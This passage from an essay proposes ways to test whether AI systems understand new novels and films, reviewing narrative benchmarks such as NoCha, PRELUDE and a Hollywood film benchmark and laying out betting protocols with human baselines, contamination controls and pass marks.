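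Models sometimes fail to apply knowledge because the test doesn't elicit it. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, asked small models about short social scenes. Llama-3.1-8B, a model from 2024, identified what a character knew or believed 99.4% of the time but correctly predicted what the character would do only 28.9% of the time. Guessing between the two possible answers would have scored 50%, so something was steering the model towards the wrong one. Reminding the model of the character's state of mind raised its prediction score to 63.2%. Opponents have to decide beforehand whether to allow such reminders, because remembering what a character doesn't know is part of following a story.

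### What the review of benchmarks found

These weaknesses are common in tests of language models generally. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and 29 experts examined the 445 that introduced relevant benchmarks. Nearly every paper had a weakness. While 78.2% defined the ability they set out to measure, almost half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% gave evidence that the test measured that ability, 32.4% compared models with people, and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty. In 27.0%, the designers chose questions at least partly because they were easy to obtain. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics contest that bans calculators. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score doesn't predict how well a model will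 handle harder arithmetic.

They make eight recommendations to designers:

1. Define the ability, and measure its parts separately.
2. Keep other skills, such as following a format, out of the score.
3. Choose questions that represent the whole task.
4. Explain the limits of any reused material.
5. Check for contamination and hold some questions back.
6. Report uncertainty and use statistics to compare models.
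7. Study the errors.
8. Argue explicitly that the test measures the ability.

The percentages are rough. One expert read most of the papers, and on the 46 that two experts read, their chance-corrected agreement was moderate, at 0.52. The review also misses benchmarks that companies released without going through a conference. The recommendations don't depend on the exact figures, and the seventh is especially useful in a dispute about understanding. If a system's wrong answers come mostly from misnumbered replies, they are no evidence that it misunderstood the story.

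### Features of a better test

A test of understanding has to rule out the other ways a system could produce good answers. Suppose that in a story written last week, Anna tells her husband she has never been to Lisbon, and on their first evening there she directs the taxi driver through the back streets from memory.

| How a system could answer without understanding | What the test needs | Example |
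|---|---|---|
| It remembers the story or a discussion of it | Unseen material | The story is newer than the training data |
| It copies a sentence from the text | Questions whose answers the text doesn't state | Has Anna been to Lisbon before? |
| It responds to a familiar phrase | Varied wording | Is this Anna's first visit? |
| It produces each answer separately | Consistency checks | The answers to those two questions must fit together |
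| It recites a plausible summary | Application as well as explanation | How will Anna feel if an old neighbour greets her in front of her husband? |

Testers can strengthen the consistency check by changing a fact. If Anna spends the flight memorizing a street map, her directions are no longer good evidence that she lied. A system that still accuses her is probably following a stock plot about secretive wives. Consistency alone is not enough, though, because a system that misreads the episode may give the same wrong account every time.

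Explanation and application need separate scores. Most people speak their own language correctly without being able to state its grammar, so a system that predicts Anna's behaviour well but explains it clumsily has done the more important part. Mancoridis and colleagues warn about the reverse pattern, a good explanation followed by wrong predictions.

People have to take the same test as the machine, with the same pass mark. A reader who gets 95% of questions right, with random errors, will answer all ten questions about an episode correctly only about 60% of the time. A sceptic who demands ten out of ten from the machine would have to conclude that this reader doesn't understand two in every five episodes.

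## Testing whether a system understands a new novel

In 2022, Marcus predicted that in 2029 AI would be unable to "read a novel and reliably answer questions about plot, character, conflicts, motivations, etc.", a prediction that Manifold copied. He added that the key would be "going beyond the literal text". The 2024 bet limits inferences beyond the text to what would be clear to ordinary people. Questions about even a very short story can go far beyond its text.

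> Every Friday Mr Okafor buys an almond pastry and a plum one. He eats the almond pastry on the bench outside the bakery and takes the plum one home. One Friday in March he asks only for the almond. The baker slips a plum pastry into the bag and doesn't charge for it. Mr Okafor walks as far as the corner, looks in the bag, comes back and puts the money on the counter.

| Kind of question | Example | Good answers |
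|---|---|---|
| Literal | What does he usually do with the plum pastry? | He takes it home |
| Inferential | What has probably changed by March? | The person he took it home to has died or left |
| Interpretive | Why does he come back to pay? | He doesn't want pity; he wants to go on buying it for that person; he dislikes owing anyone |

A system could answer the literal question by copying a sentence. No sentence states the answer to the inferential question, but most readers would agree on it. Readers would disagree about the interpretive question, and all three answers in the table are reasonable. But it would be unreasonable to answer that he is afraid of the police, because nothing in the story suggests it.

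*NARRABENCH* (Hamilton, Wilkens and Piper, 2025) makes nearly the same distinction. It calls a question "deterministic" if it has one correct answer, "consensus" if readers' answers cluster clearly, and "perspectival" if answers legitimately vary. It classes plot, conflict and motivation, three of the four subjects Marcus names, as perspectival. That label fits some questions about motives better than others, because nearly everyone would agree on why Mr Okafor stopped asking for the plum pastry. Still, a test with only questions that have one right answer leaves out much of what Marcus predicted.

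Most existing tests barely cover style, perspective or the way a story creates suspense. Hamilton and colleagues surveyed 78 benchmarks and found no available data for half of them. The other 39 covered about 27% of the 50 kinds of narrative task on the researchers' list, mainly questions about what happens in a story.

### What existing tests measure

Three benchmarks come closest to testing the claim. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024) introduced NoCha, which tests whether a system can tell if statements about recent novels are true. *PRELUDE* (Yu, Chung and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a system can tell if an invented past for a character fits the book. *SagaScale* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses software to write questions about long novels.

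| Test | Books | Items | People's score | Best model's score in the original study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NoCha | 67, including 63 from 2023 and 2024 | 1,001 pairs of claims | 97.4% of single claims | 55.8% of pairs |
| PRELUDE | 13 established novels | 795 invented pasts | 82% | 68.7% |
| SagaScale | 103 novels with encyclopedia entries | 1,124 questions | – | 79.6% |

The scores are not comparable across rows. Guessing earns 25% on NoCha, about 50% on PRELUDE and almost nothing on SagaScale.

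NoCha keeps the guessing score low by scoring claims in pairs. Someone who has read a novel writes a true claim about it and a false one that differs in a single respect. In an example on the NoCha website, one claim is that a character cannot work out which portal a key opens, and the other is that she can. The first is true because the "key" is really a cure for a poison and opens no portal. The system is given the whole book and one claim at a time, and it gets credit for a pair only if it judges both claims correctly. Random guessing would get half the claims right but only a quarter of the pairs. Always answering "true" would also get half the claims right, but none of the pairs.

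Scoring by pairs lowers the scores considerably. If a system knows the answer to a share *k* of the pairs and guesses at random on the rest, it gets *k* + (1 − *k*)/4 of the pairs right. GPT-4o's score of 55.8%, the best in 2024, corresponds to a *k* of about 41%. The same system would get about 71% of single claims right. None of the models with downloadable weights did better than random guessing, probably because they favoured one of the two answers.

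Karpinska and colleagues also checked how much of a book was needed to judge the claims. In a sample of 121 pairs of claims, 12.4% needed only a sentence or two and 47.9% needed the whole book. Models averaged 59.8% on the sentence-level pairs and 41.6% on the whole-book pairs. People who had read the same books agreed with 148 of 152 labels, so they got about 95% of the pairs right even if the four disagreements were all in different pairs.

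These model scores are now out of date. In 2025, Yu and colleagues wrote that models had "largely conquered" NoCha's public portion. That portion covers only classic novels that are out of copyright, which models know from training, so success on it is weak evidence about new novels. Karpinska and colleagues keep the rest private, but those books are ageing too, and a model trained in 2026 may well have seen novels from 2023 along with their reviews.

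Even with new books, NoCha would test only part of the claim. Its statements give the system inferences to check, whereas Marcus asks for a system that can make the inferences itself. NoCha's designers also removed or revised statements that seemed subjective.

NovelQA, an older test, has weaknesses that NoCha was meant to correct. It uses novels that are freely available online. About 35% of its questions need several pieces of evidence, but Karpinska and colleagues object that these include simple counting questions, such as how many times a character jumped off something and ran.

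PRELUDE deals with memorized books by asking new questions about them. Language models invented episodes from characters' earlier lives, and people who knew the novels well decided whether each one fitted the story. They rejected an episode in which a general in *Romance of the Three Kingdoms* learned magic from a hermit, because no general in the book uses magic. Yu and colleagues found that 88% of the items needed evidence from more than one part of the book.

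PRELUDE's 13-point gap in accuracy between people and machines is less informative than it looks, because the two had different access to the books. The people had read the books and could consult them, while the models received either no text or extracts of about 20,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The gap is based on the 68.7% that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored from memory, and extracts lowered its accuracy to 63.3%. Yu and colleagues put the gap at more than 15%, using a score called F1 that weighs performance on both labels. The explanations are more informative. People gave a correct answer with sound reasoning 79% of the time, while no system that Yu and colleagues checked did so more than 51% of the time. With only two possible answers, a system can often be right for a bad reason, so a good test should also ask for evidence from the book.

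SagaScale gave models whole novels. A language model wrote questions from each novel and its Wikipedia or Baidu page, and the researchers then dropped every question that any of four leading models could answer without the book. This and other filters cut 11,584 questions to 1,124. When the researchers later tested models on the remaining questions without the books, none scored above 11.7%, so memorized answers contributed little to Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of 79.6% with the full text.

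The filter removes questions that models can answer from memory, which probably include many of the obvious ones a reader would ask. Du and colleagues also had a model discard critical opinion from the encyclopedia pages, so the test has hardly any interpretive questions. Of 100 questions they checked by hand, 95 were fully correct, which suggests that a perfect reader would score about 95%.

### Evidence from 2026

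Some newer results suggest that current models rarely fail to combine facts when given the right passages. In *Narrative World Model* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 answered all 176 questions about a long story when given the relevant chapters, and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 175. When an ordinary search method chose the passages, each model answered 17.6% of the questions. Claude had helped check the questions, but Gemini's result makes favouritism unlikely to explain the scores. A sceptic who tested either model through a poor search tool would wrongly conclude that it can't combine facts from the story.

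Models may still struggle with long novels. *Too Long, Didn't Model* (2026) reports that none of seven leading models kept a stable understanding of novels beyond 64,000 tokens, or about 50,000 words, which is half the average length of a NoCha book. But Du and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy held steady up to a million tokens. The tasks may explain the difference. SagaScale consists of specific questions, while the other test requires a plot summary, the layout of the story's world and the time that passes in it, all of which depend on the whole book. *Attention Flows* (2026) argues that "retrieval is not comprehension" and therefore compares how people and models summarize entire novels.

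Fiction.liveBench helps separate difficulty with a story's length from difficulty understanding its characters' minds. According to Epoch AI, it has 36 questions about 30 stories from a writing website and presents each story at several lengths, from almost the shortest version that keeps the key details up to the original. A system that can answer questions about the short version but not the original has a problem with length.

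The sceptic's best evidence concerns ambiguity. *The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 236 questions written by linguists, philosophers and literary scholars. Even the strongest models struggled with ambiguity, literary style and misleading assumptions. In one question, a speaker promises a lot of backstory and gets the reply "Drop the lore man", which could mean "tell me" or "leave it out". An answer had to give both readings for full credit. Another question asked how a speech shows Othello's jealousy, although he makes the speech before he suspects anything.

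The texts are short, and the standard is an expert's ideal answer, which is higher than what would be clear to ordinary people. Still, the results suggest that a test on novels should include interpretive questions. If models now handle most questions with one right answer, a test limited to those would miss the part of Marcus's prediction that is most likely to hold.

### Scoring questions with several defensible answers

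If an interpretive question is scored by how well an answer agrees with readers' answers, a system could beat nearly all careful readers just by giving the most conventional answer every time. Suppose 15 people explain why Mr Okafor came back to pay. Seven say he didn't want pity, five say he wanted to go on buying the pastry for the absent person, two say he disliked owing money, and one gives an answer nobody else gives. A system that gives the most common answer agrees with seven of the 15, or 47%. A person agrees with only 30% of the other readers on average, because many people hold minority views.

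For *LitArc-Bench*, Su, Wei and colleagues (2026) had 81 adults rate their feelings at seven points in short literary excerpts, then compared each reader with the average of the others. The typical correlation was 0.52 for how pleasant the feeling was and 0.27 for how intense it was, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A model can match the average more closely than a typical reader does without reproducing the range of readers' responses. The study measured feelings rather than interpretations, but comparing each reader with the rest is useful for both because it shows how much agreement one can reasonably expect.

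It is better to ask whether other readers accept an answer than whether they gave it themselves.

1. Several people read the book and answer the question separately, each pointing to a passage that supports the answer.
2. A different group of readers sees all the answers, including the system's, without knowing who wrote them.
3. Each of them decides whether a careful reader could hold that view of this book.
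4. An answer earns credit if most of the group accepts it.
5. The testers compare the system's share of accepted answers with the human readers' share.

Under this method, the answers about pity and dislike of debt can both earn full credit, while the answer about the police earns none. The method also allows for good ideas that nobody expected. *From annotation to reasoning* (2026) recommends collecting several human answers, leaving room for further readings, and judging a model's unexpected interpretation against the text.

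A system might still pass with safe, vague answers such as "he has mixed feelings", so graders should reject any answer that would fit most stories. Some questions should also ask for two different explanations and the textual evidence for each, which tests for the weakness that Foster and colleagues found.

### The market on Manifold

The creator of the Manifold market on Marcus's prediction plans to settle it by choosing a novel published after the model was trained, putting the whole text in the prompt and asking questions about it. A commenter had suggested that a chatbot with enough study guides could explain why Lady Macbeth washes her hands. The creator replied that the test excludes books like *Macbeth* because the play and most of the analysis ever written about it are in the training data.

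The commenter then asked how good the answers had to be. Matching Cliffs Notes, a series of study guides for school pupils, seemed a low bar, so perhaps the system should reach the level of an undergraduate literature thesis. The creator rejected both comparisons because the test would consist of questions and answers, not long essays. But a short answer can be as shallow as a study guide or as perceptive as a good thesis, so someone still has to decide how good is good enough. The wording of the 2024 bet sets the standard at what is clear to ordinary people. This is a better standard because it demands less than a thesis but can easily include things that no study guide mentions.

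Another trader doubted that AI would be able to do this and posted a short story as evidence. A man walks past a fence behind which patients chant "10". He looks through a hole, a stick pokes him in the eye, and the chant changes to "11". ChatGPT answered that the numbers were arbitrary. Someone later posted an answer from DeepSeek's R1 explaining that the patients were counting their victims. But the story is an old joke, so R1 may have memorized the explanation. The failure is better evidence than the success, although the model that failed is long out of date.

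The creator's plan deals with contamination better than either example, but it uses only one novel, does not specify the number of questions, and has no human readers or pass mark.

### A protocol for the novel

*Reading Subtext* (2024) is a small precedent for this test. Writers supplied unpublished short stories and judged models' summaries of them. The models of the time could analyse themes but were unreliable on subtext and the narrator's voice. The protocol below extends this approach to novels. It tests the claim that an AI system can answer questions about a new mainstream novel as reliably as an ordinary careful reader.

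1. **Novels.** Both sides agree on a list of publishers and number every novel for adults that those publishers will release in a given season, leaving out sequels. A public lottery picks 50. If a publisher refuses to supply a manuscript, the next number replaces it.
2. **System.** The company fixes the model version before any manuscript leaves a publisher. The believer chooses the prompts and tools, but the system may not search the web or receive human help.
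3. **Questions.** For each novel, the believer and the sceptic each appoint a writer, who reads it and writes 12 inferential and eight interpretive questions. Neither writer sees any output from the system.
4. **Screening.** Five graders read the novel and answer the questions separately. An inferential question stays if at least four of them agree on the answer. An interpretive one stays if they find at least two answers that the book supports. A random draw then takes six inferential and four interpretive questions from each side, 20 in all, and keeps the others in reserve.
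5. **Closed-book control.** The system answers the 20 questions from the title and publisher's blurb alone, in a session separate from the main test. Five people who have read only the blurb do the same. If most of these people get a question right, a reserve question replaces it. If the system gets at least four more right than they do on average, the testers treat the novel as leaked and replace it.
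6. **Readers.** Five other adults who read a few novels a year answer the questions with the book to hand. They also answer five literal questions, and anyone who gets more than one of those wrong is replaced for not having read carefully.
7. **The system's turn.** The system receives the full text and the same questions. Everyone's answers have a limit of 60 words and must cite a supporting passage.
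8. **Marking.** An assistant puts all the answers into the same plain format and shuffles them. The five graders first mark each answer and then check its passage, without discussing them. The majority decides, and an answer that relies on an invented event is wrong.

The graders who screen the questions and the readers who set the human baseline are different people. If the same people did both, they would do well partly because the testers had kept questions they could answer, as happened with the human panel on ARC-AGI-2. The novelist can settle factual disputes but shouldn't mark interpretations, since what the novelist intended may not be clear to any reader.

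The pass mark for a single novel is the highest score that at least 95% of the 250 human readings reach, and the testers fix it before they look at the system's results. If readers get 90% of questions right and their errors are independent, 95.7% of readings will score at least 16 out of 20 and only 86.7% will score at least 17, so the mark is 16. The test is void if the mark would fall below 15, which protects the sceptic against a mark that is too low because the readers were careless. Even at 15, a system that answers only 80% of questions correctly would fail about a fifth of the novels.

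The overall result depends on the number of novels the system fails. The pass mark for each novel is set so that people fail at most 5% of the time, so the believer can name 5% as the failure rate of a reliable system. Suppose the sceptic names 20% for an unreliable one. If the test uses 50 novels and permits up to five failures, a system that fails 20% of novels passes the test 4.8% of the time, and one that fails 5% of novels fails the test 3.8% of the time. A system that fails 10% of novels would pass about 62% of the time. If the pass mark is 16 and errors are independent, a 20% failure rate corresponds to answering about 84% of questions correctly. Counting novels rather than questions also allows for errors that cluster within a book.

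A smaller test with 14 novels and no permitted failures would protect the sceptic equally well, but a system as good as the human readers would fail it about half the time.

The full version is affordable. A novel of average NoCha length takes about seven hours to read at 250 words a minute. If 12 people read each novel and work 12 hours each at $25 an hour, a test with 50 novels costs $180,000. That is well below the million dollars per task suggested in the 2024 bet.

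### Objections that would remain

If the system passes, a sceptic could still suspect that it had seen the books. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) cautions that using newly published text reduces the risk of contamination but cannot rule it out. Unpublished manuscripts are safer, but an author may have edited chapters with a chatbot, and the company may have trained on those conversations. The testers can ask authors about this and exclude any affected books. The closed-book control should also catch most leaks that matter, because a system that remembered the plot would do much better on it than people who had read only the blurb.

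The test also doesn't answer the objection that ordinary readers are too low a standard. One commenter on the Manifold market thought it would be a long time before AI could say intelligently who the protagonist of Nabokov's *Pale Fire* is, a question on which scholars disagree. Passing this test would be no evidence that a system could contribute to that debate. Opponents could test for that ability by keeping the design and replacing the readers with literary scholars, but they would then be testing a different claim from the one in the bet.

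A pass also wouldn't show that the system understands every kind of novel, because it could fail every novel with some unusual structure and still stay within the five permitted failures. The sceptic can test such novels separately.

If the system fails, the believer's best remaining objection would be that graders disliked the way it writes about feelings, even in 60 words of plain text, and rejected interpretations they would have accepted from a person. The testers should therefore publish the inferential and interpretive scores separately. If the system did as well as people on inferences and worse only on interpretations, the believer could ask new graders to mark the interpretations again after someone had reworded all the human and machine answers. If the system also did worse on inferences, the graders' taste would be a weak explanation, because at least four of five graders had agreed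 on those answers beforehand.

Searle's objection survives either result, because it doesn't concern the answers.

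## Testing whether a system understands a film

In their 2024 bet, Marcus and Brundage require more of a system that watches a film than of one that reads a text. Existing tests cover only some of the requirements.

| What the viewer must do | Closest existing test | What that test leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Say who the characters are and what their conflicts are | Questions and true-or-false claims about whole films | New films |
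| Explain motives and how they changed | Questions about characters in sequences of pictures | Sound and movement |
| Follow the plot twists | Scattered questions about plot and causes | Whether the viewer revised an earlier belief |
| Know when to laugh | Predicting laughter at stand-up shows | Films |
| Summarize without inventions | True-or-false claims about whole films | Mistakes in the system's own account |
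| Summarize without spoilers | None of those discussed here | – |

### Sound and picture

Unlike a novel, a film divides its information between sound and picture. Suppose a comedy contains these scenes.

> Leon tells his dinner guests that the soup is his grandmother's recipe. While he talks, the camera moves to the kitchen bin, which is full of cartons from a restaurant. An hour later in the film, one of the guests eats at that restaurant and sees the cook, an old woman whose photograph hangs in Leon's hall.

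Someone who only hears the dinner scene will think Leon is a proud cook. Someone who watches it with the sound off can see that the food came from a restaurant, but won't know what Leon said about it. Someone who sees and hears the scene will conclude that he is lying, but will have to partly revise that conclusion an hour later, when they learn that the recipe really was his grandmother's.

Film characters say much of the plot aloud, so a system that reads only the subtitles can answer many questions, sometimes by accident. If someone asks at the end whether Leon lied about the recipe, the system will correctly answer no, but only because it had no information about the cartons. A good test therefore needs questions that people can't answer from the sound or the picture alone, and it should require evidence for each answer.

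### The Hollywood benchmark

*Evaluating Multimodal Narrative Understanding of Popular Hollywood Films* (Bamman, Chang and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Classical Hollywood Narrative Benchmark, a test built from 61 popular films released between 1929 and 1963. Seven of the researchers watched the films and wrote 779 questions, each with four possible answers. The questions cover plot, character, setting, the order of events, symbolism, objects, the portrayal of social groups, and who knows what and when. One asks for the order in which four characters are arrested, and another asks whether a character or the audience is first to see a doctor enter the room.

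Bamman and colleagues first gave three leading models only the title and year of each film. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 answered 39% to 41% of the questions correctly, where guessing would give 25%. The researchers then removed 151 questions that the models tended to get right, which left 628 questions and lowered their average score to 25%. They removed 39% of the questions about social groups but only 13% of those about setting, probably because people discuss social groups much more online.

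The best score on the remaining questions was 61.1%, by Gemini 3 Flash.

| What Gemini 3 Flash received | Score |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 26.6% |
| 256 frames, no sound | 39.3% |
| Written descriptions of 30 frames a minute, no sound | 46.0% |
| Subtitles alone | 48.1% |
| Written descriptions of short clips with sound | 58.9% |
| The whole film with sound | 61.1% |

The model scored 22 points higher with the whole film than with the 256 frames, but sound may not account for all of that difference. In a 90-minute film, 256 frames is one every 21 seconds, so the model also received much less visual information. The two rows with written descriptions give a better comparison. Adding sound raised the score by 13 points between those rows, though some of that gain may be due to movement in the clips. Adding the picture to the subtitles also raised the score by 13 points. Testing the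 whole film with the sound off would be a cleaner control.

These results do not show what the strongest models can do. Bamman and colleagues ran the full test on Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and some small open models, and used three larger models only to find memorized questions. Only Gemini 3 Flash received whole films with sound. Someone who believes AI can understand films can fairly say that 61.1% is the score of a small model.

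The closest later result is for a larger model tested on much shorter material. *CineMME* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that Gemini 3 Pro answered 67.7% of multiple-choice questions correctly about clips of up to five minutes. Six graduate volunteers scored 77.6% on a sample of 161 questions. The gap is smaller than on the Hollywood films, but five-minute clips don't require viewers to remember anything for an hour. Stronger models than Gemini 3 Pro were available by November.

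### Why people missed 18%

People scored 82.0% on a sample of 133 Hollywood questions about ten films. They were members of the research team who had not written those questions. They could go back to the film as often as they liked, so poor memory is unlikely to explain most of their 24 mistakes. Bamman and colleagues attribute the mistakes to scenes that are easy to miss and questions with more than one defensible answer.

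It matters which reason is more common. If the viewers overlooked things, 82% is a fair measure of how well careful people do. If half of the mistakes came from faulty questions, even a perfect viewer might score only 91%, and a system could lose points for sensible answers. Testers could check each mistake by showing the relevant scene to a new viewer. If the new viewer chooses the official answer, the first viewer missed something; otherwise, the question is probably faulty.

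The human sample may also have been easier. It had 13.3 questions per film, close to the average of 12.8 before the researchers removed the memorized questions and well above the 10.3 that remained afterwards. People therefore probably answered some questions that the researchers had dropped from the models' test because they were too easy to answer without the film.

### Movie Facts and Fibs

*How Well Do Vision-Language Models Understand Movies?* (Zaranis, Farinhas and colleagues, 2025) applies NoCha's method of paired true and false claims to 53 old films. Its test, Movie Facts and Fibs, has 868 pairs, which focus on events that a viewer should remember. People who watched each film once and answered from memory judged both claims correctly in 84.1% of pairs. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did so in 63.8%, and guessing would give 25%.

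With subtitles alone, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 58.9%, so adding frames raised the score by only five points. With frames alone it scored 37.9%, which was worse than its 45.4% from just the title and year. Zaranis and colleagues deliberately chose films with few online reviews, but an obscure film can have a famous plot. For example, their selection includes *The Little Princess*, which is based on a much-loved children's novel. Providing a plot synopsis lowered the score to 27.9%. The model may have rejected true claims because the synopsis didn't mention them, and each such error would have made it fail the whole pair.

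For some of the claims, the researchers also gave the model frames from the relevant scene instead of frames spread across the film. Its score on those claims rose from 59.4% to 74.0%, so part of its difficulty was finding the scene. Finding it is part of following a film, though someone who believes the model understands films could call this a problem of search rather than understanding. Cinema-goers have to connect the cartons in Leon's bin with a restaurant an hour later without being shown which frames are relevant.

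The comparison between people and models is not quite even. People heard the soundtrack, while the models had only frames and subtitles. People also judged the two claims in each pair at different times, so some may have remembered the first when they judged the second. The models judged every claim separately.

### When the picture gets in the way

Liu and colleagues found that removing the picture can raise a model's score. Without the picture, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 79.4% to 67.5% on questions about visible facts, but rose from 65.7% to 69.0% on narrative questions and from 68.2% to 74.4% on questions about sound. They suggest that the picture distracts the model from the dialogue. The rise on narrative questions is small enough that it could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the picture helped the model answer them.

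Another test used mismatched sound. The open model MiMo-v2.5 scored 54.9% with the right soundtrack, 43.3% with a shuffled one, and 33.2% with only the question and the possible answers. The shuffled soundtrack shows whether a system connects sound with picture, because both are still present.

Gemini 3 Pro was much worse at matching speech to faces. Its estimates of when people spoke overlapped with the correct times by 68.3%, but its estimates of where the speaker's face was overlapped with the correct positions by only 7.7%. The low score may be weak evidence of whether it knew who was speaking, because the task required coordinates for a box around the face once a second, and a system could know that Leon is talking without being able to draw the box. Asking who says the line would be a fairer test.

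### Motives that change

The bet also requires a viewer to explain how motives changed. *MultivationBench* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026) tested something similar with 1,000 stories told in pictures and text. In one story, Debbie sits alone at a formal dinner and reaches for a phone. The official answer at that point is that she is curious. Two pictures later, the phone shows a family photograph, and the official answer changes to say that she wants to feel close to her family.

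People did much better than the models. On questions about motives, worded in everyday language and based on a scheme of eight human needs, people picked exactly the right set of answers 78.6% of the time, compared with 52.9% for the best model. With a finer scheme of 16 desires, people scored 63.9% and the best model 30.7%. Without the pictures, Gemini 3 Flash's share of exactly right answers over the whole test fell from 35.7% to 13.6%, although its score for partly right answers hardly changed. The text was often enough to give a rough idea of the motive, and the pictures helped to narrow it down.

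Chung and colleagues also report that no model answered every question correctly on more than 0.8% of the stories. That figure means little without a human score to compare it with. Each story has about 16 questions, and if people's mistakes were independent, their scores imply that they would answer every question correctly on only about 0.2% of stories. The real human figure would be higher, because mistakes tend to cluster.

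Some of the official answers are also debatable. Once the photograph appears, one option marked wrong is that Debbie wants to check that her family is safe, though a reasonable viewer might think so. Answers about motives are better marked by whether other viewers accept them, as in the test for novels.

The most useful idea for a film test is to ask the same question at two points in the story. Testers can pause the film after the dinner and ask who made Leon's soup and whether he lied about it, then ask again at the end. A viewer who has followed the twist should change part of the answer and be able to say why. Pauses also help detect contamination. If a system explains at the first pause that Leon's grandmother cooks at the restaurant, and no human viewer has guessed it, the system has probably come across the plot before.

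### Copyright and fame

Researchers want to share their films so that others can repeat the test. This is easier with old films, which are more likely to be out of copyright, but a model is also more likely to have learned their plots in training.

Even finding old films is laborious. Bamman and colleagues searched American copyright records for films from before 1931 and later ones whose owners had failed to renew their rights. They also had to check whether the underlying stories were still protected. Nobody renewed the copyright in *It's a Wonderful Life*, for example, but the story it is based on is still under copyright. Relying on clips other people have posted online is also risky. When Liu and colleagues checked their 975 clips in July 2026, they could find records for only 925.

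A wager has an advantage over a benchmark here because it has to be settled only once. The opponents can use unreleased films, with the distributors' permission, without ever publishing the films themselves. After the films come out, the opponents can publish the questions, answers and marks so that anyone who has seen a film can check the verdict.

### Knowing when to laugh

To laugh at the right moments, a system has to distinguish a joke from a character's laughter. In an example from *SMILE-Next* (2026), a woman laughs because a conversation makes her nervous, and a model wrongly attributes her laughter to amusement. A film can also make a joke without any laughter or speech on the soundtrack. An audience would probably laugh when the camera reaches Leon's bin, but a system with only the subtitles would have no evidence of the joke.

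Real audiences' reactions provide a standard for testing a system. In *Timing In stand-up Comedy*, Zribi, Cafiero and colleagues (2026) used software to find the laughter in 90 filmed stand-up shows and tried to predict whether a new laugh would start within two seconds. Given a moment just before a laugh and another moment, their best method ranked the one before the laugh higher 64.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A method that used only the timing of earlier laughs did almost as well, at 64.3%. These predictions relied on measurements such as posture and type of camera shot, so they don't show whether a leading AI model understands the jokes. But they do show that audible laughter in a recording gives hints about later laughs, so the system should get the film's own soundtrack, without an audience.

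Testers could record three preview audiences watching a film and count a laugh when at least two of the audiences laugh at the same moment. Using three reduces the influence of one loud person who sets off the rest of the room. The system then lists the moments when it predicts an audience will laugh. Suppose a 90-minute comedy gets 60 laughs, and the system lists 80 moments, 45 of which each match a different laugh to within three seconds. It has found 75% of the laughs, and 56% of its predictions are right. Eighty moments chosen at random would match about five laughs.

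Both percentages matter, because a system that predicted a laugh every few seconds would catch every real one. People need to do the same task, watching alone and pressing a button whenever they think a cinema audience would laugh. They will miss some laughs too, since people often laugh because others are laughing. If a system predicts the audiences' laughs about as well as these viewers do, it knows when to laugh in the sense the bet requires, even if it finds nothing funny.

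### Spoilers and inventions

A summary can fail by revealing too much or by being wrong, so testers should check for these separately. "Leon's grandmother works at the restaurant" is true but a spoiler, while "The guests walk out when they see the cartons" is an error rather than a spoiler, because the guests never walk out.

Two people check the summary for made-up details by splitting it into single statements and looking for each one in the film. A system that can recognize false claims written by someone else, as in Movie Facts and Fibs, may still make up its own. Requiring a summary with no mistakes would again be too strict, since a careful person who gets each statement right 98% of the time will make at least one mistake in 18% of ten-statement summaries.

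Spoilers are harder to define. Before anyone reads a summary, five people who have seen the film can each list the facts they would not have wanted to know before watching it. Any fact on at least four lists counts as a spoiler. This would miss hints, such as "Leon is more honest than he seems", so testers should also give the summary to people who haven't seen the film and ask them to guess the twist. If they guess it more often than people who have read only the distributor's description, the summary has given something away.

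A system could pass both checks by writing "A man gives a dinner party". The test should therefore also require the summary to identify the main characters, what they want and what stands in their way.

### A protocol for the film

The following test adapts the protocol for novels to the claim that an AI system can follow a new mainstream film as well as an ordinary first-time viewer.

1. **Films.** A public lottery picks 24 of the films that an agreed list of distributors will release in a given season, leaving out sequels, remakes and adaptations. Festival premieres can fill gaps if they already have a distributor, since many festival films are not mainstream.
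2. **System.** The company fixes the model version before the first public screening. The system receives the picture and sound, and otherwise the rules are the same as for novels.
3. **Questions.** A writer from each side watches the film and writes questions about plot, motives and twists, including some for two pauses. At least half should need both sound and picture.
4. **Screening.** Five graders watch the whole film, three other people only hear it and three only see it. A question counts as needing both if at least four graders give the same answer and at most one of the other six does. Questions about motives can have several accepted answers, as long as the partial viewers seldom reach any of them. A random draw takes 20 questions, ten of which need both.
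5. **Viewers.** Five other adults who haven't seen the film watch it once, answering the questions for each pause before they continue. At the end, they can go back to find evidence. They also write a summary of 150 words.
6. **The system's turn.** The system does the same tasks. At each pause it has received only the film up to that point.
7. **Controls.** In separate sessions, the system answers the questions from the title and trailer alone, from the sound alone and from the picture alone. The trailer session is the closed-book control, so five people who have seen only the trailer also answer the questions, and the testers replace leaked films as in the test for novels.
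8. **Marking.** The graders mark the answers blind, as before, and other people check the summaries for inventions and spoilers.
9. **Laughter.** For the comedies in the sample, the testers compare the system's predictions and the viewers' predictions with the preview audiences.

The system passes a film if it reaches the pass mark on both the questions and the summary. The testers set these two marks so that at least 95% of the 120 human viewings would pass. They judge the system's laughter predictions once, across all the comedies, because many films have too few laughs to score separately. The opponents could require the system to come within ten percentage points of the viewers' average, both for the share of laughs it finds and for the share of its predictions that are right.

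With 24 films and up to three failures allowed, a system that fails 30% of films would pass the film-by-film part 4.2% of the time, and one that fails 5% would not pass 3.0% of the time. This is less demanding than the test with 50 novels, which was designed to catch a system that fails on 20% of them. A system that fails 15% of films would pass about half the time. A sceptic who finds that too lenient can insist on 50 films, provided the distributors will supply them.

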